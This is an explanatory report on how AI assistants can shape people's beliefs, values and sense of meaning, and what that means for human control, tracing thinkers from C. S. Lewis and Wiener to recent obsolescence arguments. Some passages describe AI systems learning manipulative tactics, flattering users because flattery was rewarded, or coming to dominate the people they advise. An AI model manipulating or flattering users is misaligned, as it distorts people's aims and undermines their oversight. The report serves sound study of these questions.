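# AI influence on human belief and meaning, and what it implies for human control

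## What it means to shape a belief, a value or a sense of meaning

Artificial intelligence (AI) can affect people by acting in the world or by changing their minds. The debate over AI influence on human belief and meaning is about changing minds, specifically whether advanced AI could alter what people believe, how they interpret events and what they find worth living for, and whether people under that influence would still control their future. The first warnings date from the 1940s, and the question became practical when large numbers of people began to talk with AI assistants, programs that answer in ordinary language. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude, cites a figure of over 800 million weekly users in 2025 for another assistant, ChatGPT.

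In this report, belief-shaping means any influence, intended or not, that changes what people believe, value, attend to or find meaningful. Some researchers define persuasion almost as broadly. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) counts shifts in preference, attention and identity as persuasion, and grades AI on a scale from the median human to the superhuman persuader. However, its definition covers only influence that aims to get people to do what the influencer wants.

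Suppose Joyce, a payroll clerk who has worked at the same hospital for eleven years, asks an assistant one evening whether she should leave. She thinks her pay is normal, but learns from the answer that it is about a fifth below the local average. As the conversation goes on, she begins to blame her manager's silence about a promotion on contempt instead of overwork. She starts to value independence over security, which had always come first for her. By midnight, she sees her eleven years at the hospital as time she spent waiting for her life to begin, though she used to see them as useful work for sick people.

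Joyce is invented, but her evening is fairly ordinary. Luettgau and colleagues found in 2025 that people report following AI advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, cites that result alongside a more reassuring one. When researchers varied how well an AI justified its moral advice, few people adopted the badly justified advice. So an AI can influence someone like Joyce, but she has some ability to resist it.

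### Four targets of influence

Her pay was a matter of *belief*, something she holds true about the world. She can check it against a salary survey.

She changed her *interpretation* of her manager's silence without learning any new fact about the manager. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a doctor who does not want to use a scarce treatment on a very ill ninety-year-old who insists on having it. The doctor could tell her that 90 percent of patients survive the treatment. Instead he tells her that 10 percent do not, and she refuses it. Both statements are true, so a fact-checker would find no error.

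Joyce's *values* determine what she weighs in a decision and how heavily. Sharma and colleagues use the word for deep guiding principles that hold across many situations, not for a passing preference for one job over another. Joyce's shift from valuing security to valuing independence would count as a change in values, because it will affect where she lives and whom she relies on as well as where she works.

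The last of the four is her *sense of meaning*, her understanding that her life and actions make sense, have purpose and matter. This is the hardest to assess. The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that each kind of mental state has its own ideal: beliefs should be true, attention should go to what is most relevant, and emotions should suit the situation. There is no agreed ideal of this kind for judging whether eleven years in a payroll office were well spent.

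The four are also connected, so changing one can change another. In a second case of Gorin's, Jacques believes that only God's existence gives life meaning, and that a life without meaning would not be worth continuing. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, brings him the strongest arguments against God's existence that he can find. Jacques thinks them over calmly and accepts them. Losing the single belief that God exists takes away his whole sense of meaning, and he kills himself.

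### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion changes someone's mind by offering reasons that the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. For example, showing Joyce a sourced salary survey along with the pension she would lose by leaving her job is persuasion, while inventing an application deadline is manipulation.

Recent work on AI draws a similar line. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) distinguishes reasons that a person can consciously evaluate from influence that often works covertly and bypasses deliberation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "rational persuasion" only for honest argument that leaves people authentically endorsing their new beliefs. It adds that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

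They disagree because manipulation is hard to define. Philosophers have offered four main accounts of it, and each has trouble with some clear case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) collects most of these cases.

One account ties manipulation to deception, or more broadly to trickery. This covers Iago, who plants false suspicions in Othello, but not a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone. The parent knows exactly what the teenager wants and believes nothing false, yet gives in anyway. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Michael Klenk calls the trickery account the most influential but argues that it fails.

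Gorin argues that manipulation need not bypass reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as well as people claim. He gives the example of a sceptical politician who quotes Scripture to win religious voters. The politician needs those voters to reason, because he wants them to infer that he is like them and so deserves their support. James is a stronger counterexample because he uses only good arguments, and Gorin concludes that a person can manipulate with good arguments alone. Defining manipulation as bypassing reason can also include too much. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body work on people's feelings even when they contain no new information, and they are not obviously manipulative.

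Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that the target does not notice and could not easily notice. This definition fits software fairly well, but it leaves out guilt trips, which are manipulative even though they are hard to miss. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) accept this objection in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* but keep covertness as a proxy for manipulation, arguing that more covert influence is on average more manipulative.

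Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King treat manipulation as a kind of pressure that falls between persuasion and coercion. Their example is a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. This account covers nagging and guilt trips but leaves out pure misdirection, where the victim feels no pressure.

Joel Rudinow (1978) joined these accounts with an "or", though that leaves open what trickery and pressure have in common. Shlomo Cohen (2025) drops strict conditions and treats manipulation as a cluster of features that an influence can have to varying degrees. The working definition above also uses an "or", and it excludes James's case, though many readers will feel that he manipulated Jacques. That exclusion is acceptable for the question of human control, because what James did is belief-shaping on any definition.

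### Why influence alone is no wrong

Suppose Joyce puts security first because her parents lost their jobs when she was nine. Nobody would accuse her parents of manipulating her. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* rejects the idea that autonomous people create their values from nothing, since culture deeply influences everyone and nobody would then be autonomous. Autonomy requires the capacity to assess one's values critically. Schools, religions, friends and novels all shape values, and at their best they also build that capacity.

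Sharma and colleagues extend the same tolerance to AI. They do not treat a change in behaviour, deference or even the loss of a skill as a harm in itself. A sailor who forgets how to steer by the stars once she has satellite navigation does not lose her ability to see the world accurately or act on her values.

Influence can be wrong even when some influence is unavoidable. Defenders of "nudges", small changes in presentation that steer a choice without forcing it, point out that a cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level. The same reasoning would excuse the order in which an assistant presents its answer, since something has to come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers cannot help bumping into each other, but a man who uses the crush to shove a rival off the train before a job interview has still wronged him.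 *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) finds an ethical problem even with influence that serves healthier habits or better learning, wherever the process bypasses reasoning or consent.

### Endorsement and adaptive preferences

Almost everyone agrees that brainwashing undermines self-government, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), philosophers have not agreed on why. Two of their ideas provide usable tests.

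The first test is whether a person would endorse the influence if she saw how it worked. It draws on Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker can want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. In Frankfurt's view, people govern themselves when they act on a desire they want to act on. Applying the test to Joyce would mean giving her a full explanation of her evening, including why the system produced that sympathetic tone and what it left out. The influence passes if she then stands by her new priorities and fails if she feels used.

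An influence can also shape whether a person endorses her own desires, which is a weakness in Frankfurt's view. Thorough indoctrination supplies both a desire and satisfaction at having it, and on a strict version of Frankfurt's view the origin of these attitudes makes no difference. John Christman and Alfred Mele therefore focus on the person's reasoning, and ask whether she can still question the new attitude and drop it if she finds good grounds. This standard is demanding for someone who consults an assistant every day, because she may well use the same assistant to do the questioning.

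Jon Elster tests a preference by asking where it came from. His *Sour Grapes* (1983, republished 2016) discusses the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. If justice is measured by whether wants are satisfied, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, since he does not want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was sure he would never get them, so his preference can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster calls such preferences adaptive.

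Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, attributes the fault to covert influence, because the fox is necessarily unaware of what explains his change of heart. Someone who deliberately trains herself to want less knows the explanation, and may become more autonomous by doing so. Sandven (1999), in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality*, disputes Elster's starting point and denies that fitting one's wishes to one's circumstances fundamentally conflicts with autonomy.

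A contented fox could pass Frankfurt's test and fail Elster's, so neither test can replace the other. Elster's test could count either for or against the assistant's influence on Joyce. Perhaps she once hoped to train as a nurse, could not afford it, and told herself that she preferred payroll. In that case, the conversation may have undone an adaptive preference. But if the assistant then suggests only remote office jobs for months, and she comes to want nothing else, it will have produced a new one.

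### Influence that nobody intends

No engineer planned for Joyce to resign. The Stanford entry on manipulation describes how such things can happen unplanned. An algorithm tests many versions of a website and keeps those that raise a chosen measure, such as time spent on the site. It can end up with tactics that anyone would call manipulative if a person used them.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes an incentive for AI systems to change people. A system's reward often depends on what people do, so if it can change them easily, doing so is one way to raise the reward. This incentive tends to grow with the system's power to influence people, because a system whose outputs barely affect anyone has little to gain by trying.

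Intent requires more, though perhaps not a mind. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman take up a definition under which a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some independence, without assuming that it has human-like intentions. Under the planning definition, an assistant would have intent if its working notes contained a plan to keep Joyce talking by alarming her, but not if it had come to flatter users because they rewarded flattery.

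Who is to blame for an influence is a separate question from whether it occurred. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) considers the designer's incentives and intentions, and raises foreseeable harm, as in negligence law, as an alternative to strict intent. Even among humans, it is doubtful that manipulation requires intent. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, and makes them feel guilty without consciously meaning to. Joyce's priorities have likewise changed, whether or not anything planned it.

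### The two parts of human control

Human control is people's ability, individually and together, to set aims by their own judgement and to bring about outcomes that match them.

The familiar fear of losing control to AI is that a machine will ignore its instructions or resist shutdown, so that people can't carry out their aims. Joyce's assistant drafts the resignation letter she asks for, compares job offers accurately and stops when she closes the window. She can probably get more done than before. But none of this shows whether she formed the aim of leaving by her own judgement.

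An aim rests on beliefs about the situation and on values that rank the options. Joyce wanted fair pay before the conversation and still wants it afterwards, but once she believes that she earns a fifth less than her peers, her aim changes from staying to leaving. Her judgement has improved if the figure is right, but if it is wrong, her new aim is based on an error, and the more efficiently she acts on it, the further she gets from what she cares about. Massimo Renzo holds that in manipulation "our practical agency is coopted by the manipulator and turned against itself". On his view, the manipulator needs the victim's ability to act to be intact.

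Sarah Buss objects that manipulation does not take away anyone's choice, and so does not undermine autonomy. She is right that Joyce still chooses. But a false belief can keep a person from getting what she set out to get, even when she keeps her values and her power of choice, and it seems odd to say that she is then in control.

Sharma and colleagues use an example that separates distorted beliefs, values and actions. A resident must decide whether to support a development that would clear a local forest. After talking with an AI, she might wrongly believe that the forest is degraded scrubland. She might know the facts but yield, without noticing, to pressure to rank economic need above the trees. Or she might judge the matter for herself and then send in an AI-drafted comment that misstates her position. The first two distort her aim, while the third is a failure to carry it out. Sharma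 and colleagues do not count acting effectively on inauthentic values as empowerment. They found severe potential for such distortions in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

Groups are vulnerable in the same way. Officials can count every vote honestly, and a government can carry out the result faithfully, even after voters' understanding of the issue has shifted in ways few of them would endorse if they saw how it happened. Similarly, an off switch protects people only while they can still recognise a reason to use it.

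Small distortions can also compound. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who acts on a false belief or a borrowed value may end up in circumstances that reflect the distortion, and then makes the next decision from there. Joyce, for example, will already be in the new job when she next asks the assistant for advice.

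## The first warnings that makers and machines could set human aims, 1943 to 1976

The fear that somebody might one day decide what everyone else wants predates any program that could hold a conversation. C. S. Lewis, a literary scholar and Christian writer, raised it in his February 1943 lectures on education for the University of Durham, published as *The Abolition of Man* (1944). He expected the tools to be selective breeding, conditioning before birth, and education and propaganda backed by "a perfect applied psychology", and did not have computers in mind.

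Lewis began with an English textbook for older schoolchildren. It describes a tourist who calls a waterfall sublime, and explains that the man is only describing his own feelings. Lewis thought that a boy who read this would come to treat every judgement of value as an unimportant report of somebody's feelings. The boy would believe he was doing his English homework, but ten years later he would take a side in a moral controversy because of an assumption he didn't remember acquiring. Lewis suspected that the textbook's authors hardly knew what they were doing to him. If so, nobody intended to shape the boy's beliefs in this way.

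Older education shaped children's feelings too, and Lewis approved of it. A Roman father who told his son that it was sweet and seemly to die for his country believed what he said. Lewis compared him to a grown bird teaching young birds to fly. A teacher who thinks the idea is nonsense, but wants boys to feel it because the country needs soldiers, is more like a poultry-keeper, who shapes his birds "for purposes of which the birds know nothing". The two differ in whether the adult answers to the same standard as the child. Lewis called that standard the Tao, his name for a core of morality that he found in Chinese, Hindu, Greek, Jewish and Christian thought and took to be objectively true.

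### From power over nature to power over descendants

Lewis's main argument starts from the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. Anyone who can pay may use them, but their makers or owners can refuse to supply them. Users are also targets of the bombs that aeroplanes drop and the propaganda that the wireless carries. Contraception lets the living decide who will be born. Lewis concludes that humanity's power over nature is really power that some people hold over others, using nature as the instrument.

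The novelist Ayn Rand objected to this in a marginal note, reproduced on the website Lewisiana, calling it unbelievable that anyone could think giving people new knowledge meant gaining power over them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar objection more patiently in *On the Abolition of Man* (2024). He argues that selling someone a flight is not comparable to bombing them, and that one person's gain in power need not be another's loss. But he accepts that new tools often create new ways for some people to dominate others, which is all Lewis needs for the rest of his argument.

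Lewis then extends the argument across generations, each of which shapes the next and resists the one before. If one age learned to make its descendants whatever it pleased, later people might inherit wonderful machines, but that age would already have settled how they used them. Lewis pictures a single dominant age, perhaps the thirtieth century, that throws off the influence of its ancestors and fixes the values of everyone who follows. Only a small group within that age would hold the power, so a few hundred people would rule billions.

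Lewis's warning depends on a technique for shaping people that works, and he knew that earlier ones had failed. Plato wanted the state to bring up infants, and Locke wanted children to have leaky shoes and no taste for poetry. Lewis was thankful that the obstinacy of real mothers, nurses and children had defeated such plans. He assumed that future planners would have an irresistible technique, but he did not show that one was possible.

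Carlsmith thinks advanced AI could plausibly supply it, but he denies that later generations would then be slaves. In his example, someone can create either Alice, who wants only paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy. The new person will receive a machine that can produce either paperclips or joy. The creator chooses Bob, knowing how he will use it. Bob can think for as long as he likes, and nobody cages or threatens him. His values have causes, as everyone's do, and Carlsmith sees no reason why a deliberate cause should make him less free than an unintended one. He also thinks creating Bob is very different from breaking into Alice's house at night and altering her brain.

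This seems a good answer to the charge of slavery. It is a weaker answer to Lewis's claim about who rules, because the creator still decided what the machine would make. It also does little to ease concern about people who are already alive. Joyce, the payroll clerk, had values before she consulted an assistant, so changing them would be more like altering Alice than creating Bob.

### What guides the people who choose

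Lewis called the ruling few the Conditioners. They know how to produce a conscience, so they have to decide what kind to produce. They can't rely on duty to decide, because they are also deciding whether people should go on feeling any duty. They can't appeal to kindness or concern for posterity either, since they know how to manufacture those too. Once they regard every value as a product, they can act only on desires that nobody ever claimed were right, and those desires depend on heredity, digestion and the weather.

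Lewis did not assume that the Conditioners would be wicked, and he allowed that some of their impulses might be kind, but he saw nothing to make the kind ones win. He therefore concluded that humanity's final victory over nature would leave everyone subject to nature, in the form of the Conditioners' impulses. He considered the objection that most people want much the same things, such as food, art and a long life, and that the Conditioners could simply provide them. He answered that people do not all want the same things, and that the Conditioners would still need a reason to work for anyone else's benefit.

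This is the weakest part of the argument. Carlsmith points out that people do not stop holding a value when they learn where it came from. Someone with the power to make humanity love cruelty can refuse because she loves joy and can see what would follow. Lewis would object that her love of joy is one of the values in question, so she cannot use it to decide. But she has to judge by something, and she can do so without any confusion about where her values came from. Carlsmith adds that if there is no objective morality, Lewis's standard condemns the Roman father along with every other parent. The prospect of tyranny does not show that an objective morality exists, either. Particular rulers may well turn out as Lewis feared, but that would depend more on their characters and on who could stop them than on their theory of value.

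To explain how anyone could shape future values without tyranny, Carlsmith looks at how the influence works. It matters whether people consent, understand what they are getting into, and can decline. The method matters too. He is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but very unhappy at the idea of their doing it by adjusting his neurons. He thinks this would hold even if there were a set of true values, because knowing the truth would not entitle anyone to force others to believe it.

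Carlsmith allows exceptions. If a Nazi were about to kill five children, and a bystander's only weapon were a dart with a drug that would make the Nazi permanently kind, Carlsmith would fire the dart, because the man is about to commit murder. He would not do the same to a harmless neighbour who stacks paperclips in her backyard, however strange her values. Small children are a harder case, since they have no settled outlook that a parent could consult, and Carlsmith thinks adults remain partly unformed as well. He admits he has no systematic answer, and he wants civilisation to become far wiser before it makes any irreversible choice about future values.

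### The governing machine

Five years after Lewis's lectures, Dominique Dubarle, a French Dominican friar trained in mathematical logic, described a machine that might do some of the Conditioners' work. His description appeared in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, in a review of *Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener's book on control and communication in animals and machines. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints the review.

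Dubarle reported that the new calculating machines could work out a shell's path in thirty seconds, a task that took a skilled person at least two days. Anti-aircraft equipment could already estimate where a pilot would be a moment later. He wondered whether a machine could similarly predict markets and public opinion. It would collect information, use average human psychology to work out how events would probably develop, and find the state's best move. This *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, would make the state the shrewdest player in every game. The state would not need violence, because everyone else would have to cooperate with its plan or face ruin.

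Dubarle did not expect a governing machine soon, because people change the rules of social life as they go along, partly in reaction to what has just happened. Pollsters had recently got President Truman's election wrong. As far as he could judge, the machine's predictions would be stable under only two conditions. Either most people would fail to understand what was happening, and skilled players would exploit their ignorance and perhaps organise ways to prolong it, or people would willingly leave the decisions to a few leaders. The machine could therefore threaten human control without convincing anyone of a particular doctrine. It works better when people understand less, so its operators have a reason to keep them ignorant.

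Wiener quoted the review at length in his next book on the subject, *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). He feared that a person or a group would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. He thought the machines were far too crude to take control by themselves. He also feared leaders who needed no machine, but governed by methods as indifferent to human possibilities as if a machine had devised them. He thought something like this was already happening on both sides of the Cold War, where officials were applying game theory to war and propaganda.

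Wiener thought Americans had plenty of know-how but very little "know-what", meaning the ability to determine what their purposes should be. He described a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player-piano but cared about its mechanism and hardly at all about the music. Human control includes the ability to set aims, and a society can lose that ability while its know-how keeps improving.

### The purpose put into the machine

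Wiener took the machines themselves more seriously in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), which described programs that learned to play checkers. Each program scored possible moves by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained and freedom of movement. It periodically reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to reflect which factors had accompanied wins. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat its programmer.

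Wiener inferred from this that designers would lose track of how a learning machine reached its conclusions, and that a fast machine might finish its task before anyone understood what it was doing. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who can't stand up because he can't feel where his limbs are. The operator may be able to stop the machine but find out too late that he should have.

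Wiener warned that if people cannot step in quickly enough, they had better check beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they really want. A machine that runs a bottle factory for maximum output could bankrupt the owner by making bottles nobody will buy. A machine that learned strategy from a war game with badly chosen rules might win on points while destroying the country it was meant to defend.

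The warning assumes that people know what they desire and that the machine does not change those desires. Wiener went further in the same article, writing that slave owners wanted slaves who were both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He reasoned that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated the actions of a duller Roman master instead of obeying his wishes. Wiener thought that machines could come to dominate people in a similar way as they became more capable. He did not say how, but the slave presumably did it largely by giving advice.

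### ELIZA and its users

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. The program replied to users who typed in ordinary English, but it had almost none of the intelligence that worried Wiener. Its best-known script, or set of rules, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's remarks into questions.

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains how the program of that name produced its replies. If a user types "It seems that you hate me", the program scans the sentence for keywords and finds "you". It then tries the templates for that keyword until one fits. One template matches any number of words, then "you", then any number of words, then "me", which splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A second rule drops the opening words, keeps "hate", swaps the pronouns and adds a stock phrase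 to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The rules don't use the meaning of "hate" and would have treated "admire" the same way.

When a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA made a neutral remark or returned to an earlier statement it had stored. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user mentions early on that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she types only "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. The program had found no keyword in "Bullies" and retrieved the old statement, though the reply looks like a therapist's insight.

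ELIZA's role as a psychotherapist helped to hide its lack of understanding. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking. Weizenbaum thought users defended their sense of being understood by crediting the program with knowledge and insight, and he called these "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". He reported that it was very hard to convince some people that ELIZA was not human. The program easily created an illusion of understanding, and he saw a danger that people might then trust its judgement.

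People's reactions to ELIZA shocked Weizenbaum. According to the University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*, people wanted to talk to it in private, therapists suggested automated therapy, and some observers believed it had solved the problem of understanding language. In Weizenbaum's best-known story, his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. In Richard Wallace's version, quoted by Seton Hill University, she was outraged to learn that he could read the logs. Weizenbaum wrote in 1976 that even a very short exposure could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", a line Simon Willison reposted on his blog in March 2026.

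"Delusional" is a strong word for wanting privacy. The stories are anecdotes about one program, and nobody measured what its users believed before and after using it. The secretary's behaviour is still striking, because she treated ELIZA as a confidant even though she knew what it was. We can't tell from her story whether ELIZA changed anything she valued or did, and researchers began to study the effects of prolonged chatbot use in earnest only about half a century later.

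### Decisions that computers should not make

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), according to Wikipedia's article on the book, Weizenbaum argued that AI might be possible but that people should never let computers make important decisions, because computers will always lack human qualities such as compassion and wisdom. He distinguished deciding, which a program can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement. A better program would not have answered his objection. He had already argued in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967) that absolute understanding is impossible for people as well as machines, and that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation.

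Weizenbaum criticized a habit of mind as much as a machine, and he called that habit the "imperialism of instrumental reason". The University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason* recounts his story of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They thought moral objections were not enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead. Weizenbaum also believed that computers were leading people to think of themselves as little more than machines. If so, computers were changing people's sense of meaning without any program having to argue for the change.

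Present-day humanists similarly argue that humans should keep making judgements themselves. But a ban on delegating important decisions would not have prevented the effects Weizenbaum saw in his own laboratory, because ELIZA affected its users without making any decisions for them.

### Influence of a machine's own

Lewis and Wiener mostly feared what people would do with powerful tools, and Weizenbaum thought that ELIZA's users supplied the understanding they found in it. None of them described a machine that steers people towards results that neither its owners nor its users chose. The French official Lucien Kalfon, in a 1980 column that Pièces et main d'œuvre also reprint, denied that computers could do this. He wrote that governing machines are not by themselves machines for influencing, because people always think up the questions. That was true of the computers he knew. Wiener's comparison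 with a clever slave suggests how that might change, but he never developed it.

Nobody had a good idea of how large such influence could be. Lewis assumed an irresistible technique, and Dubarle's main evidence about predicting opinion was a failed poll. Weizenbaum had seen strong reactions to a very weak program, which could mean that a more capable one would affect people far more, or that the reactions came mostly from the users themselves and a better program would add little.

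## The argument that people become unnecessary, 1956 to 2026

Lewis and Wiener feared that a person or machine would set other people's aims. Another argument, nearly as old, holds that machines will become so capable that nobody needs people to do anything, and that people will then struggle to see a point in their lives. This argument doesn't depend on anyone, or any machine, ruling over them.

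### Ashamed before the machine

Günther Anders, a philosopher who fled Germany in 1933, began his argument in *The Obsolescence of the Human* (published in German in 1956 and in English in 2025) with a visit to an exhibition of new machines in California in 1942. He went with a friend he calls T. When the guide demonstrated an especially intricate device, T. lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back, as if they were too clumsy to be seen near such exact machines. Anders called this Promethean shame, after the Titan who gave humans fire. In Anders's account, T. was ashamed of having been born rather than designed for a purpose, as the machines were.

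*Prometheanism*, a book built around a translation of Günther Anders's essay on shame, links shame to solitude as well as obsolescence. Anders also described a "Promethean gap", in which people's ability to produce things with technology exceeds their ability to imagine the consequences. His main example was the nuclear bomb. Christian Fuchs discusses the gap in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*.

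After the exhibition, T. could still do everything with his hands that he had done the day before. Only his opinion of them had changed. Anders thought such shame would make people give up their own judgement. He retold a story in which the American government took a decision about escalating the Korean War away from General MacArthur and gave it to a computer. The story is historically doubtful, and one man hiding his hands is little evidence of how other people feel. Anders's current publisher calls him "eerily predictive of current debates", but Against the Current (2026) stresses that his life and thought are also distant from the present.

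### Heirs and leftovers

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, looked forward to machines surpassing humans. In *Mind Children* (1988), he argued that culture had always needed human bodies and brains to carry it from one generation to the next, but could continue without people once machines could maintain and improve themselves. He expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years. He compared them to grown children who help their parents for a while and then leave to live their own lives as the parents fade away. The comparison assumes that robots would care about some of the same things people do, as parents can usually expect of their children. The view that it would be acceptable or good for machines to replace people is now called successionism.

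The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected much the same thing but was far less optimistic. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He expected machines to design better machines faster than anyone could follow. An early symptom would be unemployment, with a shrinking elite doing the truly productive work. He also hoped people could keep up by working with computers, and suggested letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments.

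Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the worry to a wide audience in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in *Wired* in April 2000. He quoted a passage by the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski, which had troubled him before he learned who wrote it. In one future the passage describes, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. In another, a small elite controls the machines and has no use for everybody else. If the elite is kind, it gives the masses comfort, a wholesome hobby, and treatment if they remain dissatisfied. These people might be happy, but they would have the status of domestic animals.

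Joy's own fears were mostly about engineered organisms and machines that copy themselves, and he wanted scientists to give up some lines of research. The kindly elite in the passage he quoted resembles Lewis's Conditioners, but it reshapes what people want so that they won't mind having become unnecessary.

### Obsolescence without an enemy

Most recent writing on human obsolescence still has extinction in view. Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?*, consider the danger from an intelligence far above humanity's and fundamentally alien to it. Bvaibhav Ankit Mishra (2026), in *Obsolescence without hostility*, asks instead what would happen to human meaning if AI simply succeeded. The argument has six premises:

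1. Nothing in principle keeps AI below human ability. The existing limits are technological and economic, and people may overcome them.
2. If they do, AI will outperform people in production, coordination, government and creative problem-solving, and will no longer require human involvement.
3. What people do will then make no difference to how things turn out for society as a whole.
4. Meaning grew out of being needed. Scarcity made people take part in common work, taking part gave them roles, and roles brought recognition and purpose.
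5. People can't make up the loss by choosing a meaning for themselves, because meaning depends on real differences between people and on outcomes that could have gone otherwise.
6. Optimisation makes outcomes uniform. Selecting whatever works best removes the functional differences between people, though nobody forbids them.

Mishra concludes that human obsolescence is a plausible long-run equilibrium and calls it "extinction by success". People would still be alive, but nothing would depend on them.

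The argument is hard to dismiss because it doesn't depend on anyone acting maliciously or any AI malfunctioning. Suppose the hospital where Joyce works adopts software that runs the payroll without errors. The hospital saves money for patients, and a payroll clerk has nothing to do. Thousands of sensible decisions like this one could bring about Mishra's future. Making AI obey its users would not prevent it, since the users would be getting what they asked for.

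### Forecasts of replacement

Few people in the industry would dispute that AI's limits are practical (premise 1). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in a lecture that researchers largely agree AI will eventually exceed human intelligence (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

Saying that AI will stop requiring people (premise 2) is a further step, though forecasters have made similar claims for years. The philosopher Lucas Scripter collects several forecasts in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (2026). Frey and Osborne estimated in a much-cited 2017 paper that up to 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. The consultancy McKinsey estimated in 2018 that automation could displace 400 million workers by 2030, or twice as many in a faster scenario.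 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2025 that up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast, people realise by 2029 that they are obsolete.

Ball disputed the sense that all this is inevitable, arguing that people who believed machines would replace humans would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is now if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago. Ball works for a company that sells these systems, and nobody can check what those people would have predicted. The published forecasts do not settle the question either, because rating a job as high risk does not predict when it will be lost, and the deadlines of 2029 and 2030 have not passed. Scripter also cites a Stanford study that found signs of displacement in entry-level jobs by 2025.

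Still, Ball seems right that a machine can beat a person at a task long before anyone abolishes the job. When cash machines took over handing out money, for example, bank tellers moved on to advising customers. Ball admits he could be wrong, particularly if companies run by AI begin to beat those run by people. Mishra's argument sets no date, so slow displacement can't refute it. But a slow change would give people more time to find other sources of meaning.

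### Being needed and being in charge

Mishra moves from people no longer being needed to people no longer affecting results (premise 3). The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm had already studied this on the scale of a single job. *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) sets out their account, on which an achievement is greater when the result is valuable, the person really caused it, it took effort or sacrifice, and the person undertook it voluntarily. Automation tends to weaken the first three. An "achievement gap" opens where people can no longer achieve something at work that they once could.

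Much depends on whether the machine leaves people to supervise it, maintain it or follow its orders. Danaher and Nyholm's example of following orders is an Amazon warehouse worker who collects goods along a route chosen by an algorithm and does not dare to second-guess it.

They presented these gaps as the mirror image of "responsibility gaps", in which a machine does harm and nobody seems to deserve the blame. Daniel Tigard replied that the comparison fails because, when a machine does everything, there is no human achievement for anyone to claim. He agreed that workers may lose chances to achieve things, which is what would matter to Joyce.

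Scripter's more fundamental reply is that automation may remove some achievements without leaving fewer overall. If AI diagnoses cancer better than most doctors, a few elite diagnosticians lose their advantage, but a rural doctor can save patients she would have lost, and saving patients is the point of diagnosis. Scripter calls this "achievement spread". An "achievement swap" happens when automation frees someone for other demanding work. An economist told him that statistics software had replaced much difficult calculation and left more time for the conceptual part of modelling, which was just as hard and more enjoyable.

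Scripter considers the objection that healing would stop being an achievement if a company sold a device that let anyone cure any disease with a touch. He answers that doctors would still have plenty of difficult tasks after AI took over diagnosis. This is a good answer for the near and middle term, which is all he claims, but it doesn't answer Mishra, who supposes that AI eventually takes over those tasks too.

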